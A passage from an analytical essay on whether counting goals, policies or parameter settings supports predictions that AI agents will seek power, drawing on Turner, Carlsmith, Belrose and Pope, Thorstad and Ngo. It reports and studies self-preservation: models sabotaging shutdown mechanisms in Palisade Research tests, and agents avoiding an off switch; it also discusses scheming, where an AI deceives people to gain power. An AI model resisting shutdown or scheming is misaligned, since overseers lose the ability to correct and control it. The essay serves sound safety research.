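- Pick a radius, pick a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the center, so the chance is 1/2.
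- Pick a random point in the disk and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies in an inner circle with half the radius, which covers 1/4 of the area.

Each method spreads the chances evenly, but over different things. The paradox disappears once we specify a physical procedure for choosing the chord. For example, spinning a pointer twice to mark the chord's two ends gives 1/3, and marking its midpoint with a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere in the disk gives 1/4.

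A 2026 forum post used the paradox to criticize the argument that a superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone because it will land somewhere in a vast space of goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The post compared choosing a space of goals to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a space of goals can distort proportions just as badly.

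One commenter replied that the choice hardly matters, because almost any distribution leaves friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds very specific information into it. Among all possible settings of the weights in an enormous neural network, the commenter argued, some would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. The author noted that almost none of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author granted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train real systems.

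The commenter is right that if an outcome is rare under every measure anyone has thought of, a person who expects it should be able to name the process that will cause it. But power-seeking is not rare under every measure. In the ten-step example, where an agent can stop for good, go left or go right at each step, 1.7 percent of lookup tables and 67 percent of final-state goals lead the agent to continue to the end. Neither measure has any special information built into it.

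### A log of every action

The forum commenter Ofer raised a similar problem for Turner's theorems. Suppose a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the model of the world includes the blog's contents. Courses of action that used to lead to the same state now lead to different ones because the blog entries differ. The states form a regular tree, in which each state branches into the same number of new states. For independent random rewards, the convergence disappears for the same reason as with the pixel-flipping agent.

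Adding a log to the ten-step example has a large effect on the share of goals that favor running to the end.

| What the final state includes | Distinct final states | Goals that favor running to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Position only (stopped, left or right) | 3 | 66.7% |
| Position and a log that ends when the agent stops | 2,047 | 50.0% |
| Position and a log of all ten commands | 59,049 | 1.7% |

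Turner answered in the post *MDPs are not subjective* that nobody is free to add states to a Markov decision process (MDP) at will. Engineers who train an agent have to decide what input it receives and what actions it can output, and the workings of the environment then determine the model. Turner treated the suggestion that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)) as a false factual claim about the agent's input. He agreed that if it were true, and reward functions could tell all those screens apart, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

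Another reader objected that this only moves the choice to the encoding. Pac-Man could have three states: the start, death by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then be best for only half of goals. The reader expected practical needs to rule out extreme encodings, since an agent with too few states plays badly and one with too many is unwieldy. Turner said that to predict the behavior of agents that people will build, we should use our beliefs about which encodings and rewards those agents will have. He didn't claim that there is one correct encoding.

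Ofer then described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Turner agreed that there is no instrumental convergence here, because nothing the customer does can limit what the chatbot writes next. Ofer thought a sufficiently capable chatbot would still hack the customer and take control of resources to secure its payments. But payment is a single goal, and Turner pointed out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals.

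Ofer argued more generally that anyone can add an action log to any environment, and that it would be absurd if instrumental convergence stopped applying because of a log that affects nothing. Turner accepted that convergence disappears for independent rewards over the logged states, but he denied that agents with the old goals would behave differently. Every old reward function has a counterpart in the logged world that ignores the log, and if the old distribution is carried over this way, the same actions are optimal as often as before. In the ten-step example, for goals that depend only on the agent's final position, running to the end is still optimal two thirds of the time, however much the log records. Drawing each logged state's reward independently would almost never produce such a goal, because thousands of states would have to get exactly the same reward.

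Turner also thought the log was unnatural because it keeps recording the agent's choices after an explosion has destroyed the agent. A security camera would not do that, since a destroyed agent can no longer affect the recording. In the table, half of goals favor running to the end if the log ends when the agent stops, but almost none do if the log never ends.

Ofer replied that the agent need not be destroyed. Its motors could be enclosed in a box where they affect nothing outside, much like the robot that keeps issuing commands after its switch has cut the power to its wheels. A complicated world may also record the agent's actions without anyone adding a log. If its laws are deterministic both forward and backward in time, the complete present state determines every past state, and therefore every action the agent took, except where two actions would have had exactly the same result.

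This is a good reason not to draw rewards independently for every complete physical state. Ofer agreed, and wanted to give simpler goals more weight. Turner answered that a log makes it simple to reward any particular sequence of actions. Without a log, reward functions that make Pac-Man begin by circling the level counterclockwise still exist, but they are much harder to write down. By this point the two hardly disagreed about the mathematics, but they did disagree about whether a claim that changes when someone adds an unread log could be what people mean by instrumental convergence.

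### Dreamland

Thorstad imagines changing the world itself, not just its description as an action log does. He starts from an example by Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down permanently. Each room contains several states and shutdown is only one, so most reward functions favor one of the rooms. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many variants of any goal as entering either room.

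Suppose the robot's off switch sent it into a Dreamland of 98 states, and its only alternatives were the charger and the window. If each of the 100 outcomes has an independent random value, pressing the switch is best for 98 percent of goals, compared with a third for an ordinary off switch.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If many similar states can count as one, we can no longer conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

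Turner has in effect accepted the first option, since he agreed that Pac-Man would tend to die if the agent could tell a vast number of "game over" screens apart. That doesn't mean Dreamland would make a good safety device. A chip with 300 bits of memory has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible states, so it is easy to build a Dreamland with more states than a model that lists only rooms and chargers. But the world outside also contains chips, and an agent that stayed outside and gained control of a second chip could bring about a relabeled version of everything Dreamland offers, and more. Dreamland has more options only if we describe it in finer detail than the rest of the world. Engineers could deliberately give an agent input that does this, but an agent that spends its life in Dreamland does no work for them.

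The second option is better than Thorstad allows. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad argued that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, we lose access to most of the theorems' results. But if each goal assigns the same value to all 98 dream states, we can treat them as one state and apply the theorem again. Two thirds of goals then favor staying out, as with the ordinary switch. We can no longer claim to have assumed nothing about the agent's values, but we had already made an assumption about them before introducing Dreamland, by treating the charger and the window as two separate outcomes. If half of all goals assign the dream states the same value and the other half assign each one a value independently, about 34 percent of goals favor staying out.

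### The same problems for policies

Counting policies runs into these difficulties too, even though a policy describes what an agent does and not what it values. A policy has an entry for each situation, so adding an action log changes the number of policies. Turner and colleagues define a policy as a rule that picks an action based only on the current state. The ten-step agent has four states (start, left, right and stopped) and three commands, which gives 3^4 = 81 such policies. Of these, 30, or 37 percent, keep the agent running to the end. One of them, for example, has the agent go left from both the start state and the left state.

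Once the state includes a log, a policy needs an entry for each of the 29,524 possible logs, and the share of policies that run to the end drops to 1.7 percent. With 100 steps and no log, the share would still be 37 percent, because a policy that doesn't stop within the first three steps never stops. So the earlier finding that power-seeking becomes extremely rare among lookup tables as the number of steps grows holds only if policies can respond to their entire history. As with goals, we could keep the old distribution, and the 37 percent share, by drawing only policies that ignore the log.

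Dreamland has less effect on lookup tables. As long as only one of the three commands leads there, a third of the tables enter Dreamland at the first step, however many states it contains. Among reduced policies, however, the share that stay out of Dreamland to the end falls from 50 percent to 1.7 percent if the agent has three real choices at every step inside it.

Lookup tables are much more sensitive to the number of commands. Suppose the ten-step agent's keyboard has eight buttons for "left", or eight for "stop". The agent's abilities and observations are the same as before.

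| What gets equal weight | One button each | Eight for "left" | Eight for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table policies | 1.7% | 35% | 0.00001% |
| Reduced policies | 50% | 89% | 11% |
| Best observation history | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best final state | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are again the shares that run to the end. Adding enough buttons can bring the share of lookup tables as close to 0 or 100 percent as we like. Goals about action-observation histories have the same weakness if they can distinguish between buttons. State-based goals are not completely immune either. If an agent that wants to end up stopped chooses at random among equally good buttons, eight "stop" buttons raise its chance of stopping at the first step from 33 to 80 percent.

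### Grouping by effects

An obvious remedy is to count actions or policies with the same effects only once. Turner and colleagues do something like this in their definition of an agent's options. For each policy, they record how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Policies with the same record count as one option. They also call two actions equivalent in a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so eight identical buttons would add nothing to the count.

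The remedy works for exact duplicates, but real buttons are rarely identical. One may click more loudly than another or warm the circuit slightly more. If Ofer is right about worlds whose laws also work backward, any difference between the effects of two actions leaves some trace forever, and a complete physical description would keep almost all actions separate. Grouping by effects would then give us the action log again. We could group actions whose effects are nearly the same, but in a long series of buttons, each might have nearly the same effects as the next while the first and last have very different effects, so someone has to decide where one group ends and another begins.

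Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, called extracting the right states from raw observations "an art performed by human designers". Turner's proposal to look at a particular agent's encodings gives a definite answer about which states to use for that agent. But a camera image can vary in many ways that make no difference to what the agent is trying to do, so an agent's input may be far more detailed than its goals. Turner later thought that the theorems are informative about an agent's internal goals, expressed in the concepts it uses for planning, and not about optimal policies for a reward function. On that view, the relevant groups are the ones the agent distinguishes, and finding them requires studying the agent.

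Grouping policies by their effects also removes much of the difference between counting policies and counting goals. If we sort the ten-step agent's policies by final state, we get three groups, and the agent runs to the end in two of them. We get the same two-thirds share by giving the three final states independent random values. In any deterministic world, counting groups of policies with the same outcome gives the same shares as drawing goals that value each outcome independently. The two methods can still give different shares when chance is involved. In the earlier example with a coin toss and six prizes, two thirds of the distinct lotteries begin with action a, but only 47 percent of goals favor it.

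Merging duplicates would be a mistake for some purposes. In Turner and colleagues' example of an agent with an astronomically large set of actions, nearly all the actions are duplicates, and two of the five final states are almost impossible to find by chance. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything about this world can get 5/6 on average, while one that learns by trying actions at random can get only 3/4. The number of duplicates largely determines what the learning agent finds, although it makes no difference to the agent that knows everything.

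## Which policies training tends to produce

Developers usually build an AI by starting with a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. They then run gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's errors on training data. To judge the danger, one would need to know what share of training runs would end in each policy. No one can calculate these shares for a large system, so people argue about which simpler way of counting policies comes closest.

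### The parallel with overfitting

Much of the debate has been about scheming, in which an AI plans to gain power while deceiving people into thinking it shares their aims. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme and still earn high reward in training, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do so. According to this argument, there are "more" schemers in this sense, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

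Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new data. To do well on new data, it must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything there. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce an overfitting network.

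In Belrose and Pope's example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums. The training data contained only 992 pairs, and nearly all the functions that get those right do very badly on the rest. They report that the share with more than 50 percent accuracy on unseen pairs is too small for standard software to compute directly. Calculated through its logarithm, the share is about 1 in 10^185,000,000, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

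This happens even though networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" image classifiers that were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 percent on test data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as with Bertrand's chord. The philosopher Michael Huemer would save the principle by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI's goal explains its behavior, we could then assign equal probability to each goal but not to each behavior. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are usually just our summaries of patterns in behavior. Even an explicit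 objective inside a system may explain little of what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick one that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a plot against the hospital's lawyers.

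They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The addition example rules out giving every function equal weight, but it can't support so low a probability, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming.

Carlsmith made a similar point in reply. He preferred a looser version of his argument, in which he claimed only that scheming deserves substantial probability while we know little about which goals training favors. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, Chinese food is a sensible guess. If we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses, we have learned little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit counts against scheming only if schemers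 lack whatever property makes networks generalize. Carlsmith had not heard a convincing account of that property, and if it is simplicity, schemers might have it too.

The restaurant example also shows that the looser version leaves out how the choice is made. The number of restaurants determines where Bob is likely to eat if he walks through a random door, but it hardly matters if he picks a cuisine first and then looks for a restaurant. Carlsmith's guess is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how Bob chooses, but researchers can study how training selects policies.

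One reader of the essay pointed to an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. When the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though an astronomical number of stranger rules also fit those episodes. Another reader answered that scheming is a special case, because an agent that understands its training can earn high reward whatever its goal is, so extra examples don't rule out any goals. That is right for an agent that already schemes, but it doesn't explain how training would produce one.

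### Functions, algorithms and parameters

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected to counting functions at all, and said that his own arguments for scheming had always concerned algorithms or parameters. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while countless others fit the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. But many programs compute the line, because we can add comments or other unused text to the shortest one. A count of programs that includes these variants can favor the line.

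A small controller shows how much the choice matters. It decides whether to press a robot's off switch in one familiar situation and one new one. It has three settings, each with two possible values. The first selects one of two algorithms. Under the lookup algorithm, the second setting determines the answer for the familiar situation and the third determines the answer for the new one. Under the uniform algorithm, the second setting determines the answer for both situations and the third has no effect.

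Suppose training has taught the controller to leave the switch alone in the familiar situation. Two functions fit this training, and one of them also leaves the switch alone in the new situation. Three algorithms fit if we count only the stored answers an algorithm uses as part of it, and two of them leave the switch alone in the new situation. Four combinations of settings fit, and three of them leave it alone. With ten new situations and a setting for each, the counts differ much more.

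| What gets equal weight | Leave the switch alone everywhere, one new situation | Leave the switch alone everywhere, ten new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Algorithms | 2/3 | 2/1,025 |
| Combinations of settings | 3/4 | 1,025/2,048 |

The last row stays above one half because the uniform algorithm ignores ten settings, so all 1,024 combinations of their values produce the same behavior. This favors consistency rather than power, since the same fractions would press the switch everywhere if training had taught the controller to press it. The result also depends on the controller's design. If the controller needed two settings to have particular values before it used the uniform algorithm, the share in the bottom right would fall to about 25 percent.

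Belrose was not persuaded by Hubinger's answer, because counts of programs rely on an idealized simplicity prior that does not resemble gradient descent. Belrose also doubted that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network is running. If the claim is instead that more parameter settings lead to scheming than to honesty, it is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that a count based on real networks would be best, but said that it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from such low-level properties.

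### Drawing networks at random

Researchers have compared gradient descent with a cruder procedure that draws parameters at random and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. If the two usually produce the same policies, counting the parameter settings that give each policy is a good way to predict which policies training tends to produce.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step). They trained a network a million times, from different random starting points, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each time they used the same 10,000 training images and recorded how the trained network labeled 100 test images, which can be labeled in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways. They also estimated how often random drawing would produce each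 labeling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The same few tens of labelings accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both procedures. The trained networks got 1.88 percent of the test labels wrong on average, compared with 1.61 percent for random drawing. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because of how parameters map to functions, and that gradient descent has only a secondary effect.

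Later experiments disagreed about this. One group drew small networks until they found some that fit up to 32 training examples, and these generalized worse than networks trained by gradient descent. Another group, using much more data, found that typical networks with low training error often did as well as trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each of which could take only two values, and a method from statistical physics that estimates how many parameter settings produce each level of accuracy. These are their results for the simplest network on handwritten digits:

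| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Stochastic gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in every comparison, though it did not always shrink between 300 and 600. Gradient descent remained better throughout. So a count of parameter settings describes training better when fewer settings fit the data.

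Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a related result for networks with continuous parameters. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function, and we draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong is at most about

wdWD/n,

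ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the amount of data therefore roughly halves the bound. The reason resembles what happens in the controller with unused settings. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these vastly outnumber the settings that fit the data but generalize badly.

The result does not hold for every design. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified setting that theorists often use to understand networks. It proves that random drawing fails to generalize when the network is wide relative to its depth, but succeeds when it is deep relative to its width.

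In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that a random draw from the distribution used to start its training would land near its trained parameters and behave almost identically to the trained model. This covers only the region around one set of parameters, and their method tends to underestimate the size of such regions, but no plausible correction would make the model common among random networks. Training can reliably find a policy even when that policy is extremely rare among random networks.

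Comparing networks that fit the same data is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose also trained one image classifier normally and a poisoned one that generalized badly. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region of parameter space, which fits the idea that good generalization is common among networks that fit the data. Still, Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't amount to random sampling.

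Almost all of these studies measure how well networks classify images or predict text of the same kind as their training data, and none counts power-seeking policies. To count them, someone would have to sample networks that fit an agent's training and see what they do when they have an opportunity to gain power. The most worrying opportunities may be unlike anything in the training data, and evidence about ordinary generalization helps least in those cases.

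### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar count only the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set, with no preference for safe goals, and then put it in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it will probably avoid shutdown. Like most work on this subject, the proof builds on the rearrangements of Turner and colleagues.

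This can happen even if the training favors shutdown. Suppose the wheeled robot is trained to press its off switch when its only alternatives are the charger and the window. The goals that fit this training are those that value being switched off above both. The robot then enters a new building where it can also reach eight unfamiliar rooms, and its goal assigns an independent random value to each of the 11 outcomes. Being switched off is best for 1/11 of all goals, but for 3/11 of those that fit the training. The training has tripled the share of goals that favor pressing the switch, yet 8/11 of the goals that fit it, or 73 percent, still favor avoiding the switch.

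Other counts give different answers for the same training. If each entry in a lookup table records only whether to press the switch, half the tables that fit the training data avoid pressing it in the new building, because training doesn't constrain that entry. If the three-setting controller is trained to press in a familiar situation, only a quarter of the combinations that fit avoid pressing in a new one. We can't use the training data to choose among these figures, because all three counts include only what fits the data.

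Krakovna and Kramar's argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the agent learns a goal. Ngo suggested, as a hypothetical, that neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan for outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward would then do well without developing convergent aims. Even if an agent learns a goal, the values it assigns to unfamiliar rooms may depend on what it learned about familiar ones. If it came to value being switched off more than being in any room, adding more rooms would not make it avoid being switched off.

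### Could an agent's values easily have been different?

Thorstad makes this last point against Turner and colleagues. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it is implausible that he could easily have had those values. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he is not much more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent with reasonable, if imperfect, training could be just as reliable.

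Whether adding harmful options matters depends on how far the agent's mistakes about them share a cause. Suppose training has a 1 percent chance of failing to teach an agent that harming people is bad. If that failure would make it misjudge every harmful option, the risk is 1 percent whether it has one such option or a hundred. But if training can fail separately for each option, with a 1 percent chance that the agent values that option above everything harmless, a hundred options give a 63 percent chance that it values at least one that highly. Thorstad's example is persuasive because people who object to robbery usually object to murder for the same reason. It is an open question how far an AI's mistakes about different options would share a cause.

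Thorstad grants that simple agents can learn the wrong goal in training. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value collecting keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer counts against the idea that advanced systems will interpret goals in absurdly literal ways. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent, because a correct answer to an ethics question may not predict the model's actions.

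### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to doubt that his theorems should have been about optimal policies. Ngo had told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. For instance, the best possible policy for human reproduction might involve being born with enormous amounts of knowledge, but we can't learn from that how people behave. Turner defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow. Ngo replied that with some simplifications, you end up describing a different phenomenon. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring his advice was a serious error that made his work much less useful.

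He also came to think that reward functions are not goals. In common reinforcement learning methods, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters. Roughly, actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. This doesn't require the network to represent the reward or have it as a goal. A robot rewarded for reaching the charger might learn to value the charger, or to follow the left-hand wall. So drawing a reward function at random is not the same as drawing a trained agent's goal at random, even if training goes well.

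In 2024, Turner sided with Belrose and Pope and joked that two of his own papers made irrelevant counting arguments. He thought a better argument would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. But he limited his optimism to models that learn to predict text and are then lightly trained on human feedback. He excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and he was still worried about people directing AI agents to carry out large projects. This exception matters because developers now train many models to work as agents.

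### Rates in current systems

Tests of language models can show how particular trained policies behave. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time to finish a simple task. The rate depended on the wording of the prompt, including how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was.

A 97 percent rate of shutdown resistance describes how often one model resists in one kind of situation, not the share of policies that resist. Each model is a single policy, and its responses can vary between runs because it chooses its words partly at random. Testing more models would give a share of policies, but only of those that a few companies produced with similar data and methods. The testers also chose situations where resistance was possible and worth looking for, so the rate may not match how often the same models would resist in ordinary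 use.

Such tests can still refute a claim that trained models never resist shutdown, which no count of possible policies could do. To predict the next model's behavior from these tests, we would need to know which features of training caused the resistance and whether the next model's training will share them.

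## What this means for state-based and history-based goals

Whether most goals favor power-seeking depends on what goals can be about, and nobody can yet tell that from how developers train their systems. Yudkowsky tried to get around this by arguing that strong optimization would remove any wasteful inconsistency that people could easily predict, so a sufficiently optimized agent would look to us as if it maximized expected utility. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo replied that maximizing expected utility means very different things depending on whether utility is assigned to states of the world or to whole histories.

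### Ngo's two definitions of coherence

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about hypothetical choices at a single moment, but Yudkowsky's claim is about behavior over time. Ngo therefore needed a new definition of coherence and considered two.

Under the state definition, an outcome is the state of the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and the total value of being in a state is that fixed value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. An agent is coherent if some assignment of fixed values to states makes every choice it has made the best one available. Under the trajectory definition, an outcome is the entire history of the universe, and an agent is coherent if some utility function over histories makes every choice it has made the best one available.

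Ngo's example is a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, although it could have stayed at any point. Under the state definition, this is incoherent, because the traveler could stay in a city it values at least as much as the other two and save $150 a lap. Under the trajectory definition, it can be coherent, because the traveler may prefer histories in which it goes in a circle.

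Any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories. As in Shah's construction, that function gives the highest value to exactly those histories in which the agent chose as it did, so the trajectory definition rules out no behavior. Ngo infers that Yudkowsky must have states in mind, because Yudkowsky treats circular trades as a sign of incoherence. But no coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over states.

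*A simple toy coherence theorem* proves that when a goal depends only on the final state, some policies are optimal only if the goal values all final states equally. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. For any two states A and B, it picks A over B when it starts in A and B over A when it starts in B, so the policy can be optimal only if A and B are equally good.

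Such policies are rare, though. If there are three states, a lookup table can assign destinations for the last step in 27 ways, and only the six that use all three destinations force the states to have equal values. Earlier steps don't matter in this world, because every state is still within reach at the end. If there are ten states, the share is about 0.04 percent. Nearly every lookup table is therefore optimal for some state-based goal that isn't indifferent between all the states. If no two states may have the same value, only tables that assign the same destination to every state can be optimal, which for ten states is one table in a billion. So even for state-based goals, how many policies coherence rules out depends on whether goals may value two states equally.

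Ngo objects to the state definition mainly because it excludes reasonable goals. For example, a writer might want a book to have at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the writer has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who follow moral rules also care about what they do along the way.

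Ngo also points out that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveler comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories. Its choices were therefore all between different snapshots, and no two of them conflict. An observer can call the trip incoherent only after deciding that sunburn and memories don't matter, and the theorems provide no basis for that decision. Ngo preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and to talk openly about goal-directedness, which is a matter of judgment. He later said he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

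### Counting policies does not avoid the choice

The dispute over whether goals are about states or histories still matters when we count policies, even if few policies seek power. Anyone who counts policies has to decide which futures are different, first to define power and then to tell when two policies are the same.

Whether an agent keeps its options open depends on what we count as an option. A stopped agent can still issue commands that have no effect. If we count each of these commands as a separate future, the agent gives up nothing by stopping, but it gives up almost everything if we count only what it can observe. Choosing what to count is the same as choosing between action-observation-history goals and observation-history goals.

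In the ten-step example, where an agent can stop for good, go left or go right at each step, counting lookup tables gave the same shares as sampling action-observation-history goals. Counting reduced policies matched sampling observation-history goals, and sorting policies by the agent's final state matched sampling state-based goals. Choosing one of these counts therefore also means choosing a goal space, even if goals are never mentioned.

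Two familiar objections to instrumental convergence are therefore the same objection. One is that hardly any policies keep power for long, and the other is that convergence disappears when goals can refer to actions. In a deterministic world, both come from giving equal weight to every sequence of actions, so neither adds support to the other. They also share their weaknesses. If random lookup tables are a poor guide to trained systems, so are goals that assign an unrelated value to every action-observation history.

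When chance is involved, the counts can differ, as they did in the coin-toss example. Anyone who counts policies still has to choose a goal space, and now also has to work out which random goals would give the same result.

Researchers who measure how goal-directed a policy is face the same choice. MacDermott and colleagues must specify which variables an agent's goal may depend on. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* scores a policy by drawing reward functions at random, much as Xu and Rivera do, so the score depends on whether the rewards are defined over states, actions or both.

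### Paths and actions

The usual division into state-based and history-based goals is too coarse for this subject. *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, contrasted preferences over future states with preferences over trajectories. A reader objected that, according to Turner, preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Byrnes answered that he meant something broader. A preference not to turn left at this moment is also a preference over trajectories, since it ranks every history with that left turn below every history without it. He later replaced "preferences over trajectories" with "other kinds of preferences".

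Both were right, but about different goals. Turner found the strongest convergence on power-seeking for observation-history goals, which depend on the whole path. Among the kinds of goals he compared, the tendency disappeared only for those that can assign value to actions apart from their effects. So it helps to ask separately whether a goal depends on the path and whether it assigns value to actions themselves.

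| Goal | Depends on the path? | Values actions apart from effects? | Does early shutdown get in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the charger at the end | No | No | Yes |
| Have someone read the book every year for 1,000 years | Yes | No | Usually |
| Never tell a lie | Yes | Yes | No |
| Issue a particular sequence of commands | Yes | Yes | Not if commands still count after shutdown |

Ngo's example goal, that a book be read every year for a thousand years, is about a history, yet it plausibly favors survival and resources more than a similar goal about a single moment would. Suppose the book has a 99 percent chance of being read each year, independently of other years. Its chance of being read in all thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Raising the yearly chance to 99.99 percent raises that figure to 90 percent. An agent that cared only about the thousandth year would gain less than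 one percentage point from the same improvement. The agent with the longer goal therefore has far more reason to pay for archives, printing presses and protection against disasters, and to survive to look after them. A human author with this goal would probably not do all this, because human authors also want other things.

Circular behavior doesn't remove the advantage of having resources either. Byrnes discusses Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. Yudkowsky presents this as self-defeating, and it is if the customer cares about the pizza. But Byrnes imagines a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth and finds the swaps cheap entertainment. That customer still needs money to continue, just as a traveler who loves circling the Bay Area needs $150 for each lap. An agent can therefore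 fail to meet Ngo's state definition and still have strong reasons to stay alive and acquire money.

A goal's time horizon also matters. Byrnes expects an agent with preferences about the world in ten years to seek power almost regardless of what those preferences are. He expects much less power-seeking from an agent that cares about the world in five seconds, especially if it gets new preferences every five seconds, and none from one that cares only about what it is doing now. The five-second goal is also state-based, so state-based goals don't guarantee convergence on power-seeking.

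Records blur the division further. A reader of Byrnes's post imagined a logbook that lists every event as it happens. A preference about the past is then equivalent to a preference about what the logbook contains in the far future. Byrnes considered two extremes. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, which is ordinary goal-seeking behavior. If the logbook is perfect, the goal is effectively about history. In the case of Ngo's author, an agent that wanted only a ledger showing a thousand years of readers might forge the ledger, but an agent that wanted the readers themselves could not get them by forgery.

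### Restricting what goals can be about

Several people have tried to justify leaving out the goals that make convergence disappear. These justifications risk being circular, because an argument meant to show that capable agents will care about consequences can't start by excluding agents that don't.

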